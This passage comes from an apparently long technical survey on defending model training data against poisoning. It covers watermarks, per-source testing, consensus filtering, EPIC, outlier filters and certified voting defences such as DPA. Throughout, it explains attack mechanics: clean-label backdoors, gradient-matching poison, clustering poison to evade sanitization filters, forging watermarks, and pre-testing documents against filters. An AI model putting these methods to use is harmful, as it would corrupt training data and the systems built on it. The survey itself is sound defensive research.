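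Recovering credentials through watermarks creates an opening for poisoning. After a website recompresses a picture, the file no longer matches the hash in its recovered credential, so software that accepts the picture has to assume the change was harmless. An attacker could add faint poison to the pixels of a watermarked picture. If the watermark survived, it would still lead to the honest photographer's credential. Rejecting every mismatch would stop this but would also discard the recompressed pictures that recovery was meant to save.

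Adoption figures mostly count the organisations and products involved. C2PA had more than 300 members in September 2025, and Leica released the first consumer camera to support its credentials in October 2023, but neither fact shows what share of pictures on the web still have a credential. Whether a developer could require credentials and still have enough training data depends on that share. If it were 1%, a dataset the size of LAION-400M would shrink to about 4 million pictures.

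### Three uses of watermarks

People use watermarks for three purposes that are easy to confuse:

- An AI company can mark its models' output so that developers can keep AI-generated content out of training.
- A dataset's owner can mark the data so that a test on a finished model shows whether it trained on them.
- A trusted party can mark approved data so that a developer can reject everything unmarked.

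Marking data defends directly against poisoning only when the mark identifies approved data. To get poison accepted, an attacker then has to add a mark or keep an existing one. If the mark instead identifies AI-generated text, an attacker who wants that text in a training set has to remove it.

### Marking AI-generated text

A widely studied scheme, published by Kirchenbauer and colleagues in 2023, watermarks text as a language model generates it. Before each new token, the software uses a secret key and the previous k tokens to randomly pick a share γ of the vocabulary, the "green list". It then adds a bonus δ to the score of every green token, and the model chooses its next token as usual. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) used γ = 0.25, δ = 3.0 and k = 2. A bonus of 3 multiplies each green token's probability, relative to tokens not on the list,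 by about 20.

To test a text, a detector with the key rebuilds the green lists and counts the green tokens. In a text of T tokens without the mark, each token has a chance γ of being green. The false-positive rate for a threshold of g green tokens is therefore

P(X ≥ g), where X follows a binomial distribution with T trials and probability γ

An unmarked text of 200 tokens should have about 50 green ones. If the detector requires at least 80, the formula gives a false-positive rate of about 2 in a million. At that rate, a developer who scanned a billion human-written texts of this length would wrongly discard about 2,000. The calculation assumes that tokens are independent, so a detector should count each repeated phrase only once.

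Paraphrasing weakens the mark. With k = 2, replacing one token can change whether that token and the next two count as green. Suppose a marked text has 120 green tokens out of 200, and a paraphrase disturbs three quarters of the text. The undisturbed quarter would have about 30 green tokens and the rest about 38, for a total of 68, below the threshold. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) state in the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* that every text watermark is vulnerable to paraphrasing and that detection is worse on short texts.

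Filtering out marked text does little against deliberate poisoning, even when the mark survives, because an attacker can write the poison by hand or use a model that adds no watermark. Young and colleagues also describe "reversal" attacks, which make authentic content look synthetic. An attacker who could do this to genuine documents might get a developer to drop them from the training set.

### Marking a dataset to detect its later use

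An ordinary image watermark usually leaves no trace in a model trained on the image, because the model does not learn patterns that do not help with its task. *Radioactive data* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2020) introduced a mark that does leave a trace in the trained model.

An image classifier first turns a picture x into a list of numbers φ(x), its features. It then compares these features with a list of weights w for each class. For each class, Sablayrolles and colleagues picked a random direction u in the space of features. They changed the pixels of that class's pictures slightly, producing a marked picture x̃ for which

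(φ(x̃) − φ(x)) · u

was as large as possible, with limits on how far the picture could change. The labels stayed the same. A model trained on these pictures can use the shift towards u as an extra clue to the class, so its weights w also turn towards u.

The test measures the cosine of the angle between u and w. For a model not trained on the marked data, u is a random direction, so the cosine averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d for d features, or about 0.044 for 512 features. The test combines the results for all classes into a p-value, the probability of a match at least this strong if the model had not been trained on the marked data. If the test flags only models with p-values below 10⁻⁴, its false-positive rate is 1 in 10,000.

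A newly trained model may arrange its features differently from the model used for marking, so the team first fitted a linear map between the two. With 1% of the ImageNet training pictures marked, the p-value was below 10⁻⁴, and accuracy changed by no more than about 0.1%. For models whose weights are secret, the team also described a test that checks whether the model makes smaller errors on marked pictures than on unmarked ones.

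Text watermarks can leave similar traces. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* reports that when a language model trains on watermarked questions and answers written by another model, the watermark is detectable in the trained model. The survey *Building Intelligence Identification System via Large Language Model Watermarking* (2024) gives p-values below 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶ as examples of strong evidence.

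### Why a dataset mark resembles a backdoor

A radioactive mark and a clean-label backdoor can both work by adding a faint, consistent pattern to correctly labelled pictures of one class. During training, the model can learn to associate the pattern with that class. Sablayrolles and colleagues compare their direction u to a backdoor's trigger and describe their method as a clean-label attack.

A backdoor needs a stronger response from the model than a dataset mark does. Its trigger has to override the rest of the picture and change the answer, while a mark only has to shift the weights enough for a statistical test to detect. The more classes the test combines, the smaller that shift can be. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2025) points out that some dataset owners use real backdoors as ownership marks. These owners query a suspect model with the trigger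 and check whether it gives the planted answer.

Because of this overlap, cleaning the data can remove legitimate marks as well as poison. *Mendata* (2023) presents its method for purifying manipulated training pictures as an attack on radioactive data too. The NSA guidance treats the overlap as a risk and gives a hidden watermark as its example of an edit that looks valid to human reviewers but affects a model.

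### Marking approved data

Zhu and colleagues designed an image-marking scheme to let people who poison their own pictures for protection, such as artists, warn authorised users. Such a warning depends on the poisoner's cooperation, but the same kind of mark could in principle identify approved data.

The key ζ is a list of d numbers, one for each colour value in a picture. The marking software picks q of these values and moves each one up or down by a small amount ε, in the direction that the key gives. The detector multiplies each colour value by the matching number in the key and adds the results:

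score = ζ · x

The mark raises the score by q × ε, and the detector accepts any picture above a threshold. For a single key shared by a whole dataset, Zhu and colleagues prove that, with high probability for a large dataset, at least a share 1 − 2ω of the pictures score below qε/4 unmarked and above qε/2 marked, if

q > (2/ε) · √(2d · ln(1/ω))

This guarantee is weak for small pictures. In the backdoor experiments on CIFAR-10, each picture had d = 3,072 colour values, and ε was 16/255. Even marking all of those values would give ω ≈ 0.22, so the theorem would cover only about 56% of the pictures.

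The measured results were much better. With 2,000 marked values, the detector's AUROC (the probability that a random marked picture scores higher than a random unmarked one) was 1.0000, so the scores separated almost perfectly in the test. Establishing a false-positive rate as low as one in a million would take a far larger test.

The same experiment shows why such a mark is a poor defence. Zhu and colleagues added the mark to pictures that already contained a backdoor called Narcissus. Its attack success rate was 95.0% without the mark and 90.4% with 2,000 marked values. A second backdoor's success rate fell from 95.5% to 80.0%. The mark and the poison are both small changes to the same pixels, so an attacker who added the poison to an already marked picture could produce the same result.

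The mark survives because, by a rough calculation, marking 2,000 values raises the score by about 125, while Narcissus typically moves it by less than 4 if its changes are unrelated to the key. Narcissus may change each of the 3,072 values by up to 16/255, but unrelated changes mostly cancel out. The attacker does not need to know the key or even that the picture has a mark.

Forging the mark on a new picture takes more work, but possibly not much more. Anyone with the key can do it, and every developer who checks the mark needs the key. An attacker without it could average many marked pictures and compare the result with an average of unmarked ones. CIFAR-10's colour values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so averaging 100 marked pictures reduces the random error to about 0.025. The mark shifts each chosen value by 0.063, so the attacker could work out the direction of about 99%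 of the shifts. Using a different mark on each picture would prevent this, but the developer would then need a separate key for each one.

Young and colleagues warn that making a detector public also allows "oracle attacks", in which an attacker submits one altered picture after another and uses the results to learn how to fool the detector. They recommend adding safeguards, such as multiple watermarks or unique keys, before releasing a detector.

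Honest users can also remove the mark by accident when they edit a picture. Cropping moves the picture's colour values out of line with the key, so this detector would probably fail unless it could work out the original position. Other image watermarks tolerate cropping, but AI editing is a newer threat. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) recommends testing every hidden mark against AI editors that use diffusion, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise. When the mark is used to identify approved data, losing it causes good pictures to be rejected but does not let poisoned ones in.

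A digital signature has nearly the opposite strengths. The table compares a signature on a picture and its caption with a robust watermark, one designed to survive ordinary changes:

| Event | Signature | Robust watermark |
|---|---|---|
| A website recompresses the picture | Check fails, good data lost | Mark usually survives |
| An attacker adds faint poison | Check fails, poison rejected | Mark usually survives, poison accepted |
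| An attacker changes the caption | Check fails, poison rejected | Mark unaffected, poison accepted |
| An attacker obtains what a developer needs to check data | No forgery possible, since that key is public | Forgery possible with the secret key |

As the second row shows, a watermark that survives recompression will often survive a clean-label attack too, because the attack changes a picture about as little as ordinary recompression does. Young and colleagues also describe "fragile" watermarks, which mild changes destroy. Checking for these could catch faint poison, but it would also reject recompressed pictures, and the watermark would still not protect the caption.

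None of the watermark studies discussed here shows a watermark stopping a poisoning attack. In October 2025, Zhu and colleagues believed their work was the first to apply watermarking to poisoning attacks. They tested whether poison and a watermark could coexist, not whether the watermark could keep poison out.

They suggest preventing forgery by adding an HMAC, a short tag that software computes from the picture and a separate secret key. Without that key, an attacker cannot make a valid tag for a new or altered picture. But the tag stops matching if a single pixel changes, so checking it would reject the same recompressed pictures as a strict hash check.

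## Choosing which data to train on

A developer who knows where each example came from still has to decide which examples to use. The simplest approach is to train a single model on only the data that looks safe. The developer can judge this by who supplied an example, whether other sites carry the same material, or how the example compares with the rest of the training set.

### Testing each source

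In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017), Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues used records of where data came from to reject poisoned data before training. They reasoned that an attacker usually controls only some sources, so a developer should judge all the data from one source together. A source could be a sensor, a version of a device's software or a Twitter account, as long as the attacker cannot falsify the record of it.

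The main version of the method needs the untrusted data, an origin record for each example, and a trusted set of examples that the developer knows to be clean:

1. Group the untrusted examples by source.
2. Train one model on all the groups and another on all of them except one.
3. Measure both models' accuracy on the trusted set.
4. If the model trained without the group does better, drop that group permanently.
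5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every group, then train the final model on the groups that remain.

An earlier method, Reject on Negative Impact, tested examples one at a time. Testing whole groups makes the damage easier to detect, because a hundred poison samples change accuracy more than a single one does. It also takes roughly one extra training run per source instead of at least one per example.

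A second version works without a trusted set. The developer randomly assigns half of each source's examples to training and half to evaluation. To test a source, the developer removes its examples from both halves, because poison in the evaluation half would distort the result.

Baracaldo and colleagues showed why this matters in a small simulation with 200 legitimate examples and 30 poison samples. Removing the poison from the training half moved the model's dividing line between two classes from 2.84 to −0.20, close to the true value of 0. But measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%, because the improved model's predictions didn't match the false labels still in the evaluation half, so the rule would have kept the poisoned source. When they removed the poison from the evaluation half too, accuracy rose from 82% to 93%, so the rule dropped the source. They reported no larger test of this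 version.

They tested the version with a trusted set on support vector machines, a simple type of classifier. In one experiment, ten honest devices and two compromised ones supplied 1,000 examples, of which 200 were poisoned. The defence began to help with 120 trusted examples, and with 280 it did almost as well as removing exactly the poisoned examples. In another experiment, on handwritten 4s and 0s, it needed about 150 trusted examples to do that well. The training set in that experiment had only 120 examples, so a developer with 150 trusted ones could have trained on those instead.

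The method can also drop honest sources. With 50 examples per device and 10% of devices compromised, the defence lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 83.4%. With 20% compromised, it raised accuracy from 62.1% to 72.8%, but perfect removal would have given 93.0%.

A more serious limit is that Baracaldo and colleagues assume the attacker wants to lower overall accuracy. A backdoor need not affect accuracy on a trusted set, so the rule might not drop the source it came from. Two cooperating sources could also protect each other by supplying the same poison. Removing either one would leave the other's poison in place, so accuracy might barely change. The team left such cooperation to future work.

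The method would be hard to use on a web corpus. Testing a million sites separately would take about a million training runs, and one site's effect on accuracy would usually be smaller than the random variation between runs.

### Requiring several sites to agree

A developer can avoid the extra training by counting how many independent sites carry the same material. The crawler collects claims, or pictures with captions, and records the addresses where it found them. The developer then keeps one copy of each item that appears on at least m independent sites. Carlini and colleagues suggested this approach for general web crawls but did not test it. They compare it to reaching consensus in distributed systems such as blockchains.

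How hard it is for an attacker to get the same item onto m sites depends on which sites the developer counts as independent. If any domain name counts, the attacker can register m new ones. If the sites must have different owners and a history of several years, the attacker has to buy or break into established sites, or find some that accept contributions from anyone. Open comment forms are a weakness because one person can post the same comment on many unrelated sites.

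Websites also copy from each other. If several sites republish Wikipedia, a single malicious edit could appear on all of them and pass the test. The developer would have to recognise these copies and count them as one source.

Pictures are harder to match than text. Requiring identical files would miss many genuine matches, for the same reason that a strict hash check rejects harmless pictures. A looser comparison could match a faintly poisoned copy of a popular picture to clean copies on other sites. Those matches would help the attacker if the developer then kept the poisoned copy.

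The rule also discards true material that appears in only one place, which could include a local newspaper's report of a council meeting, a photographer's picture of a rare beetle, or a new scientific result that nobody has yet repeated. Languages with few websites would lose more than English. The rule would also keep widely repeated mistakes. Raising m makes an attack harder but discards more true material, so the rule is best suited to facts that many people would have written about independently.

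### Dropping isolated examples during training

In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) select training examples by how they would change the model. Each example has a gradient, a list of numbers that describes how the model's error on that example changes with each parameter. Training uses these gradients to adjust the parameters.

Their method, EPIC, targets clean-label attacks on image classifiers. Suppose an attacker wants the model to put one particular picture, x_t, in the wrong class, y_adv. The attacker makes faint changes δᵢ to other pictures xᵢ but leaves their correct labels yᵢ alone. The aim is that, throughout training,

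average of ∇L(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) over the poison samples ≈ ∇L(x_t, y_adv)

Here L is the loss and ∇L is its gradient. If the two sides match closely, training on the poison has nearly the same effect as training on the target picture with the wrong label.

Most poison samples do not match well enough to matter. Among 500 poison samples in a model trained from scratch, Yang and colleagues found that 8% were enough to make the attack work, and that the attack failed without them. During training, the gradients of these effective samples move away from those of their own class. They also differ from each other, because each sample started as a different picture. EPIC looks for this isolation:

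1. Train on all the data for a warm-up period of 10 to 30 epochs (full passes through the dataset).
2. In each class, choose representative examples whose gradients are as close as possible to those of the other examples. Across all classes, these make up 10% to 30% of the data.
3. Assign each example to the representative with the nearest gradient.
4. Drop any representative that has no other examples in its group.
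5. Continue training, and repeat steps 2 to 4 every few epochs.

The software outputs a trained model and the reduced dataset. It compares only the gradients with respect to the input of the model's last layer, because comparing complete gradients would be slow.

The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, with up to 1% of the training pictures poisoned. In transfer learning, the developer trains only the last layer of a pretrained model. In the fine-tuning test, the developer also trains the earlier layers.

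| Attack | Training | Attack success without EPIC | Attack success with EPIC | Test accuracy without EPIC | Test accuracy with EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Matching | From scratch | 45% | 1% | 94.95% | 90.26% |
| Sleeper Agent (backdoor) | From scratch | 78.54% | 11.55% | 94.42% | 88.28% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Transfer learning | 86% | 1% | 94.69% | 94.80% |
| Feature Collision | Transfer learning | 40% | 0% | 94.68% | 94.81% |
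| Bullseye Polytope | Fine-tuning | 80% | 0% | 92.24% | 92.38% |

The accuracy figures come from models trained on poisoned data, so they do not quite measure clean accuracy, but they show that EPIC substantially reduced accuracy when training from scratch. Under Gradient Matching, the share of test pictures the model got wrong nearly doubled, from 5.05% to 9.74%. The pretrained models lost no accuracy. EPIC lengthened a 78-minute training run to between 88 and 110 minutes, depending on the settings. Comparing gradients took extra time, but training on fewer examples saved some of it.

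Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about how closely training on the reduced dataset follows training on the full one, but it does not guarantee that EPIC removes the poison.

An adaptive attacker would try to give the effective poison samples similar gradients, so that they group together and EPIC keeps them. Yang and colleagues argue that this would take too much computation and might weaken the attack. They did not test such an attack, and they acknowledge that a better choice of starting pictures deserves further study.

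### How poison can look typical

Grouping poison samples together had already defeated simpler filters. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied outlier removal, which gives every training example a score for how unusual it is and drops the highest-scoring ones. The developer then trains on the rest. They tested five filters, each of which dropped 5% of every class:

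| Filter | Which examples it drops |
|---|---|
| Distance from the centre | Those far from the average of their class |
| Slab | Those far from their class average along the line between the two class averages |
| Loss | Those that a model trained on all the data fits badly |
| Singular-value decomposition | Those that do not fit the main patterns of variation in the data |
| Nearest neighbours | Those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |

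All five filters judge an example by comparing it with a dataset that already includes the poison. If an attacker adds a tight cluster of poison samples, each one has close neighbours and passes the nearest-neighbour filter. A cluster also affects training more than a single odd example does, so the model is more likely to fit the poison samples and have a low loss on them.

Clustering does not defeat the first two filters in the table, because a small amount of poison cannot move a class average far. To get past one of these filters, the attacker instead searches for the most harmful examples that the filter would accept. This poison is unusual in a harmful direction, but no more unusual overall than many clean examples.

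Koh and colleagues proved that, for two common kinds of linear classifier, an attacker can cluster the poison without losing power if the filter's boundaries are fixed and convex (without dents). Two distinct poison samples, one in each class and repeated as needed, can then produce any model that a more varied set of the same size could. Dropping exact duplicates would not help much, since the attacker could add a little noise to each copy.

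The attacks added poison equal to 3% of the clean training data. The figures below are for whichever filter limited the damage most:

| Task | Test error without poison | Test error with poison and a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting spam in Enron e-mails | 3% | 24% |
| Classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative | 12% | 29% |
| Telling dogs from fish in pictures | 1% | 8% |
| Telling handwritten 1s from 7s | 0.7% | Little change |

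For the spam detector, 3% was only about 124 e-mails. The handwriting task resisted the attack because few harmful examples could look normal enough to pass the first two filters. Earlier work had proved this for small amounts of poison.

Koh and colleagues also tried existing attacks that were not designed to evade filters, and none got past the defences. A developer who had tested only against those attacks would have concluded that the filters worked.

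These results apply to linear classifiers and to attacks that lower overall accuracy, not to backdoors. The attacker had unusual advantages, including access to the clean training data and the test set. The loss filter became more effective when the attacker was wrong about the developer's training algorithm or loss function. The poisoned e-mails were lists of word counts that might not form readable sentences, so a person might have spotted them. Koh and colleagues therefore do not show that EPIC would fail, but their results are a good reason to doubt any filter that nobody has tested against an adaptive attack. Filters can also seem more effective than they are when their designers know exactly which attack to expect, as a test discussed under augmentation and paraphrase shows.

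### Detecting attacks by their effects

An attacker can make poison look typical, but a successful attack still has to change the model's behaviour. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, built a test on this fact. It needs a dataset D that the developer knows to be clean, a suspect dataset P, and an input x to check. The developer trains a model on each dataset. For every possible label y, the software calculates p_D(x, y), the share of reference examples that fit the clean model at least as badly as x does with label y. It calculates p_P(x, y) in the same way for the suspect dataset. A low value means that the label is implausible. The test then finds the label that is most plausible under both models:

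p∩(x) = max over y of min(p_D(x, y), p_P(x, y))

If p∩(x) is no higher than a chosen threshold ε, no label is plausible under both, and the test flags x as poisoned.

For example, suppose an attacker has used a small sticker as the trigger for making a model read stop signs as speed limits. For a stop sign with the sticker, the values might be:

| Label | Clean model | Suspect model | Lower of the two |
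|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Speed limit | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

If these are the only labels, p∩ is 0.02, and a test with ε = 0.05 flags the picture.

Esfandiari and colleagues prove that if the two datasets are independent and neither is poisoned, the chance of a flag is at most 1 − (1 − ε)², or 9.75% for ε = 0.05. They define an effective attack as one that makes the planted label the only plausible one under the suspect model, although it was implausible under the clean model. Any attack that meets this definition at the chosen threshold leaves no label plausible under both, so the test flags it. The result follows almost directly from the definition. It holds however much computing power the attacker has, but it depends on several assumptions:

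- The developer has reference data known to be clean.
- The order of the clean examples carries no information.
- The model chooses from a fixed, finite list of labels.
- The attacker alters existing examples and does not add new ones.

The developer also has to run the test on an input that the attack affects. A clean picture of a stop sign would not reveal the sticker backdoor. A developer who does not know the trigger could check held-out examples from the suspect dataset, but these would include the trigger only if some of them happened to be poisoned.

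The team tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. With 1% of the training pictures poisoned and ε = 0.05, the method missed 1.4% of the triggered pictures in CIFAR-10 and 1.7% in GTSRB. It wrongly flagged 1.6% of the clean pictures in CIFAR-10 and 0% in GTSRB. Against Gradient Matching on CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.15, it missed 9% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3% of clean cases.

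The test did worse against weaker poisoning. At the lowest poisoning rate tried on CIFAR-10, the backdoor's attack success rate was 69%, and the test missed 48% of the triggered pictures. The backdoor failed on only about 31%, so the test probably missed some successful attacks too. This does not contradict the theorem, because an attack can change the model's answer without meeting the strict definition of an effective attack.

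In these experiments, Esfandiari and colleagues used the original, unpoisoned version of the dataset as the clean reference. A developer who had that original could find every altered picture by comparing hashes, without training any models. The test would be more useful if the reference were a separate clean dataset, which the theory allows but the researchers did not try.

### What changes with language-model data

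None of these experiments involved a large language model, and the methods do not transfer easily to one. EPIC compares examples within a class, but pretraining documents usually have no class labels. It also drops examples after several passes through the data, while a language model may see most documents only once. The detection theorem assumes that the attacker adds nothing, but Souly and colleagues added 250 poisoned documents. Those documents all contained the same trigger followed by gibberish, so their gradients might form a cluster rather than being isolated.

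Ordinary quality filters also select data, and in Graf and colleagues' test they let through 5.5% of the extracted comments. If a filter lets through a share s of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs n of them in the final training set has to submit about n/s. With n = 250 and s = 5.5%, that is roughly 4,500 documents. A filter that let through 1.4%, matching the best CIFAR-10 result above, would raise the number to about 18,000.

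These numbers assume that the attacker does not know which documents will pass. If a developer publishes the filters, or the attacker can build a close imitation, the attacker can test documents in advance and submit only those that pass. The number of documents needed then falls back towards 250. Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data avoids this weakness, because it does not depend on recognising the poison.

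## Training separate models on parts of the data and taking a vote

Voting defences leave poison samples in the training set but limit how many models each one can affect. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced the method, usually called DPA, that most later versions build on.

### How Deep Partition Aggregation works

For an image classifier, the procedure has four steps:

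1. The developer chooses the number of shards, k.
2. Software computes a hash of each training example and divides it by k. The remainder is the number of the example's shard.
3. The developer trains one base model on each shard.
4. For each new picture, all k models predict a class, and the class with the most votes wins. In a tie, the class that comes first in a fixed list wins.

This hash doesn't have to be cryptographically strong, because any fixed calculation on the example will do. Levine and Feizi added up each picture's pixel values. With 50 shards, a picture whose values add up to 312,407 goes to shard 7, the remainder after dividing by 50.

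Training also has to be repeatable, so that the same shard always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi therefore fixed the random seed and sorted the examples within each shard before training.

### Why a few poison samples cannot change the result

If an attacker adds one poison sample, its hash assigns it to one shard, so only the model trained on that shard can change. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winning class to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two votes.

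If the attacker adds r poison samples, they reach at most r shards and reduce the lead by at most 2r. Write n₁ for the winner's votes and n₂ for the runner-up's. The winner is sure to stay ahead if

n₁ − n₂ ≥ 2r + 1

For example, suppose 50 models classify a picture: 38 vote "dog", 7 vote "cat" and 5 vote for other classes. The lead is 31, which equals 2 × 15 + 1, so the certified radius is 15. If 15 models switched from "dog" to "cat", "dog" would still win by 23 to 22. A sixteenth switch would put "cat" ahead by 23 to 22. The full theorem also uses the tie rule, which can add one to the radius when the lead is an even number.

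The proof assumes the worst case, in which every poison sample lands in a different shard and is enough on its own to change the vote of the model trained on that shard. A real attack will often need several poison samples to change one model's vote, so the ensemble may withstand many more poison samples than the certified radius.

A developer can use the guarantee without knowing whether the data already contains poison. If the vote on the developer's data has a certified radius of 15, every dataset within 15 changes of it would give the same answer. If the attacker made at most 15 changes, the clean dataset is one of these, so the poison did not affect the answer, though the answer may still be wrong.

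This protection also covers backdoors, since the developer can count the votes on a picture that contains the trigger. It is useful if models trained on clean data would classify that picture correctly. If a sticker hides so much of a stop sign that any model would misread it, voting does not help.

### Assigning and counting examples

The shard an example goes to must depend only on the example itself. Suppose a developer dealt out the pictures in order, the first to shard 1, the second to shard 2, and so on. An attacker who inserted one picture at the top of the list would move every later picture to the next shard. All 50 models could change, and the guarantee would fail. If a hash of each picture's contents determines its shard, adding, removing or reordering other pictures doesn't move it.

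Adding or deleting an example affects one shard, so it counts as one change. Altering a picture counts as two, a deletion and an addition, because the new version may hash to a different shard. A radius of 15 therefore covers 15 added pictures but only 7 altered ones. Changing a label affects only one model if the hash ignores labels, because the example stays in its shard. The budgets below count additions and deletions unless otherwise stated.

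### The number of shards

With k shards, the certified radius cannot exceed k/2, even if all the models agree. Adding shards raises this limit but gives each model less training data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. In the table, the median radius is the largest budget at which certified accuracy is at least 50%.

| Dataset | Training pictures | Shards | Average accuracy of one base model | Clean accuracy of the vote | Median certified radius |
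|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Digits are easy to learn, so a model trained on only 50 of them is right 77% of the time, and the developer can use 1,200 shards. On CIFAR-10, a model trained on 1,000 pictures is right only 56% of the time. Splitting the data into more shards weakens the models so much that the median radius falls, although the ceiling rises. With 1,000 shards, the vote is right on fewer than half of the pictures, so there is no median radius.

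Voting recovers some of the lost accuracy because the models' mistakes are spread over several classes. But the vote of 50 models still reaches only 70% on CIFAR-10, while a single model trained on the whole dataset can reach about 95%, as in the EPIC tests described earlier.

The guarantee for CIFAR-10 also covers fewer poison samples than known attacks use. It covers nine, or 0.018% of the training set, while the EPIC tests used up to 500 altered pictures, or 1%. DPA might stop such an attack, but the certificate does not prove that it would.

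### Overlapping data and a second round of voting

Jia, Cao and Gong proposed a related defence based on bagging, an older technique in which each model trains on its own random subsample. An example may then appear in several subsamples or in none. The guarantee follows from the chance that a subsample contains any poison. If a developer draws s examples from a dataset of N that contains r poison samples, this chance is about

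1 − (1 − r/N)^s

With N = 60,000 training samples, subsamples of size s = 50 and r = 200 poison samples, a subsample has about a 15% chance of containing poison. The winning class is safe if its share of the vote over all possible subsamples exceeds the runner-up's by more than twice that, or about 31 percentage points. Splitting the same data into 1,200 shards of 50 requires a similar lead. In the worst case, each poison sample lands in a different shard and affects 200 of the 1,200 models, or about 17%, so the lead has to exceed 33 points.

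Nobody can train a model on every possible subsample, so a developer using bagging has to estimate the vote shares from a limited number of models, and the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, report that bagging's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was below 40% for 10 poison samples and below 25% for 20, with an error rate of 0.1%. DPA reached 46% and 34% with no chance of error, although these two figures come from different shard counts. The comparison is slightly unfair to bagging, because its guarantee covers a somewhat wider range of attacks.

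Wang and colleagues then proposed Finite Aggregation, which uses overlapping data without random estimates. Suppose the developer wants each model to train on 1/50 of the data. The software splits the data into 800 small parts instead of 50 shards, then trains 800 models, each on a fixed combination of 16 parts. Each poison sample reaches 16 of the 800 models, which is also 1/50.

The guarantee improves because the developer knows how those 16 models vote. Suppose 10 of them vote "dog", 4 vote "cat" and 2 vote "frog". An attacker who wants "cat" to win can cut the lead of "dog" over "cat" by two votes for each "dog" model switched to "cat", by one for each "frog" model, and by none for the models already voting "cat". The lead therefore falls by at most 22, whereas the DPA calculation would allow for 2 × 16 = 32. For a budget of r, the software adds up the r largest possible reductions and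 checks that the lead is larger than their sum.

This precision requires more training. With an overlap of 16, the developer trains 16 times as many models as with DPA, each on as much data as a DPA model.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) needs less computation. DPA makes little use of models that vote for neither of the top two classes, so the paper adds a second round in which every model chooses between those two. If the top two are "dog" and "cat", a model that first voted "frog" has already scored both, so the software can use the higher score as its second vote without training anything new.

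Suppose the first round gives 24 votes to "dog", 14 to "cat" and 12 to other classes. The lead of 10 would give a radius of 4. If 9 of the 12 models that voted for other classes prefer "dog" to "cat", the second round ends 33 to 17, and the lead of 16 would give a radius of 7.

The attacker also has new ways to change the prediction, which the certificate must cover. Poison could push two classes ahead of "dog" in the first round, so that "dog" never reaches the second. It could also help "frog" replace "cat" in the second round and then beat "dog". Rezaei and colleagues calculate how many poison samples each attack needs and base the radius on the smallest number. In the example, the radius is 7 only if neither of these attacks needs fewer samples than turning "dog" votes into "cat" votes.

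The table compares the certified accuracy of the three methods that need no random estimates. The Finite Aggregation figures use an overlap of 32, except those for 250 shards, which use 16.

| Dataset | Shards | Clean accuracy of DPA | Poisoning budget | DPA | Finite Aggregation | DPA with Run-Off Election |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.8% | 100 | 92.1% | 93.0% | 92.4% |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.8% | 300 | 77.1% | 80.2% | 79.4% |
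| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.8% | 500 | 32.4% | 31.1% | 37.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 10 | 46.4% | 50.3% | 49.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 20 | 19.4% | 19.9% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.8% | 10 | 44.3% | 46.5% | 46.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.8% | 20 | 34.0% | 37.6% | 37.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.8% | 40 | 19.0% | 22.0% | 23.2% |
| GTSRB | 50 | 88.8% | 10 | 74.2% | 76.3% | 74.9% |
| GTSRB | 50 | 88.8% | 20 | 49.1% | 49.7% | 51.3% |

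The clean accuracy of Finite Aggregation is within 0.3 percentage points of DPA's, and Run-Off Election's is slightly lower than DPA's.

Shard count matters more than the choice of method. With DPA on CIFAR-10, 50 shards are slightly better against a poisoning budget of 10, but 250 are much better against a budget of 20. Using 250 shards instead of 50 lowers clean accuracy by about 14 points, whether or not anyone attacks.

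Of the two improvements, Run-Off Election seems to offer the better trade-off, because it matches or beats Finite Aggregation at the larger budgets and needs no extra training. For CIFAR-10 with 250 shards, Rezaei and colleagues report about 3 hours of training on one GPU, compared with 47 hours for Finite Aggregation.

They also claim gains of up to 27 points over Finite Aggregation, but this result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. It comes from a "boosted" version of DPA, which trains several models on each shard with different random seeds and averages their scores. For CIFAR-10 with 50 shards and a budget of 20, boosting gave 26.0% with 16 models per shard and 47.0% with 32, and the second round raised the latter to only 47.6%. It is odd that doubling the number of models added 21 points on CIFAR-10 when the same doubling added less than one on GTSRB.

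All these figures slightly understate the protection of a whole test set, because they are calculated as if the attacker could choose new poison samples for each test picture. A real attacker has to poison the dataset once. Wang and colleagues calculated that DPA with 50 shards had an accuracy of at least 68.8% on CIFAR-10 under the worst single change to the training data, compared with 67.9% by the usual count.

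### Dividing the data by date

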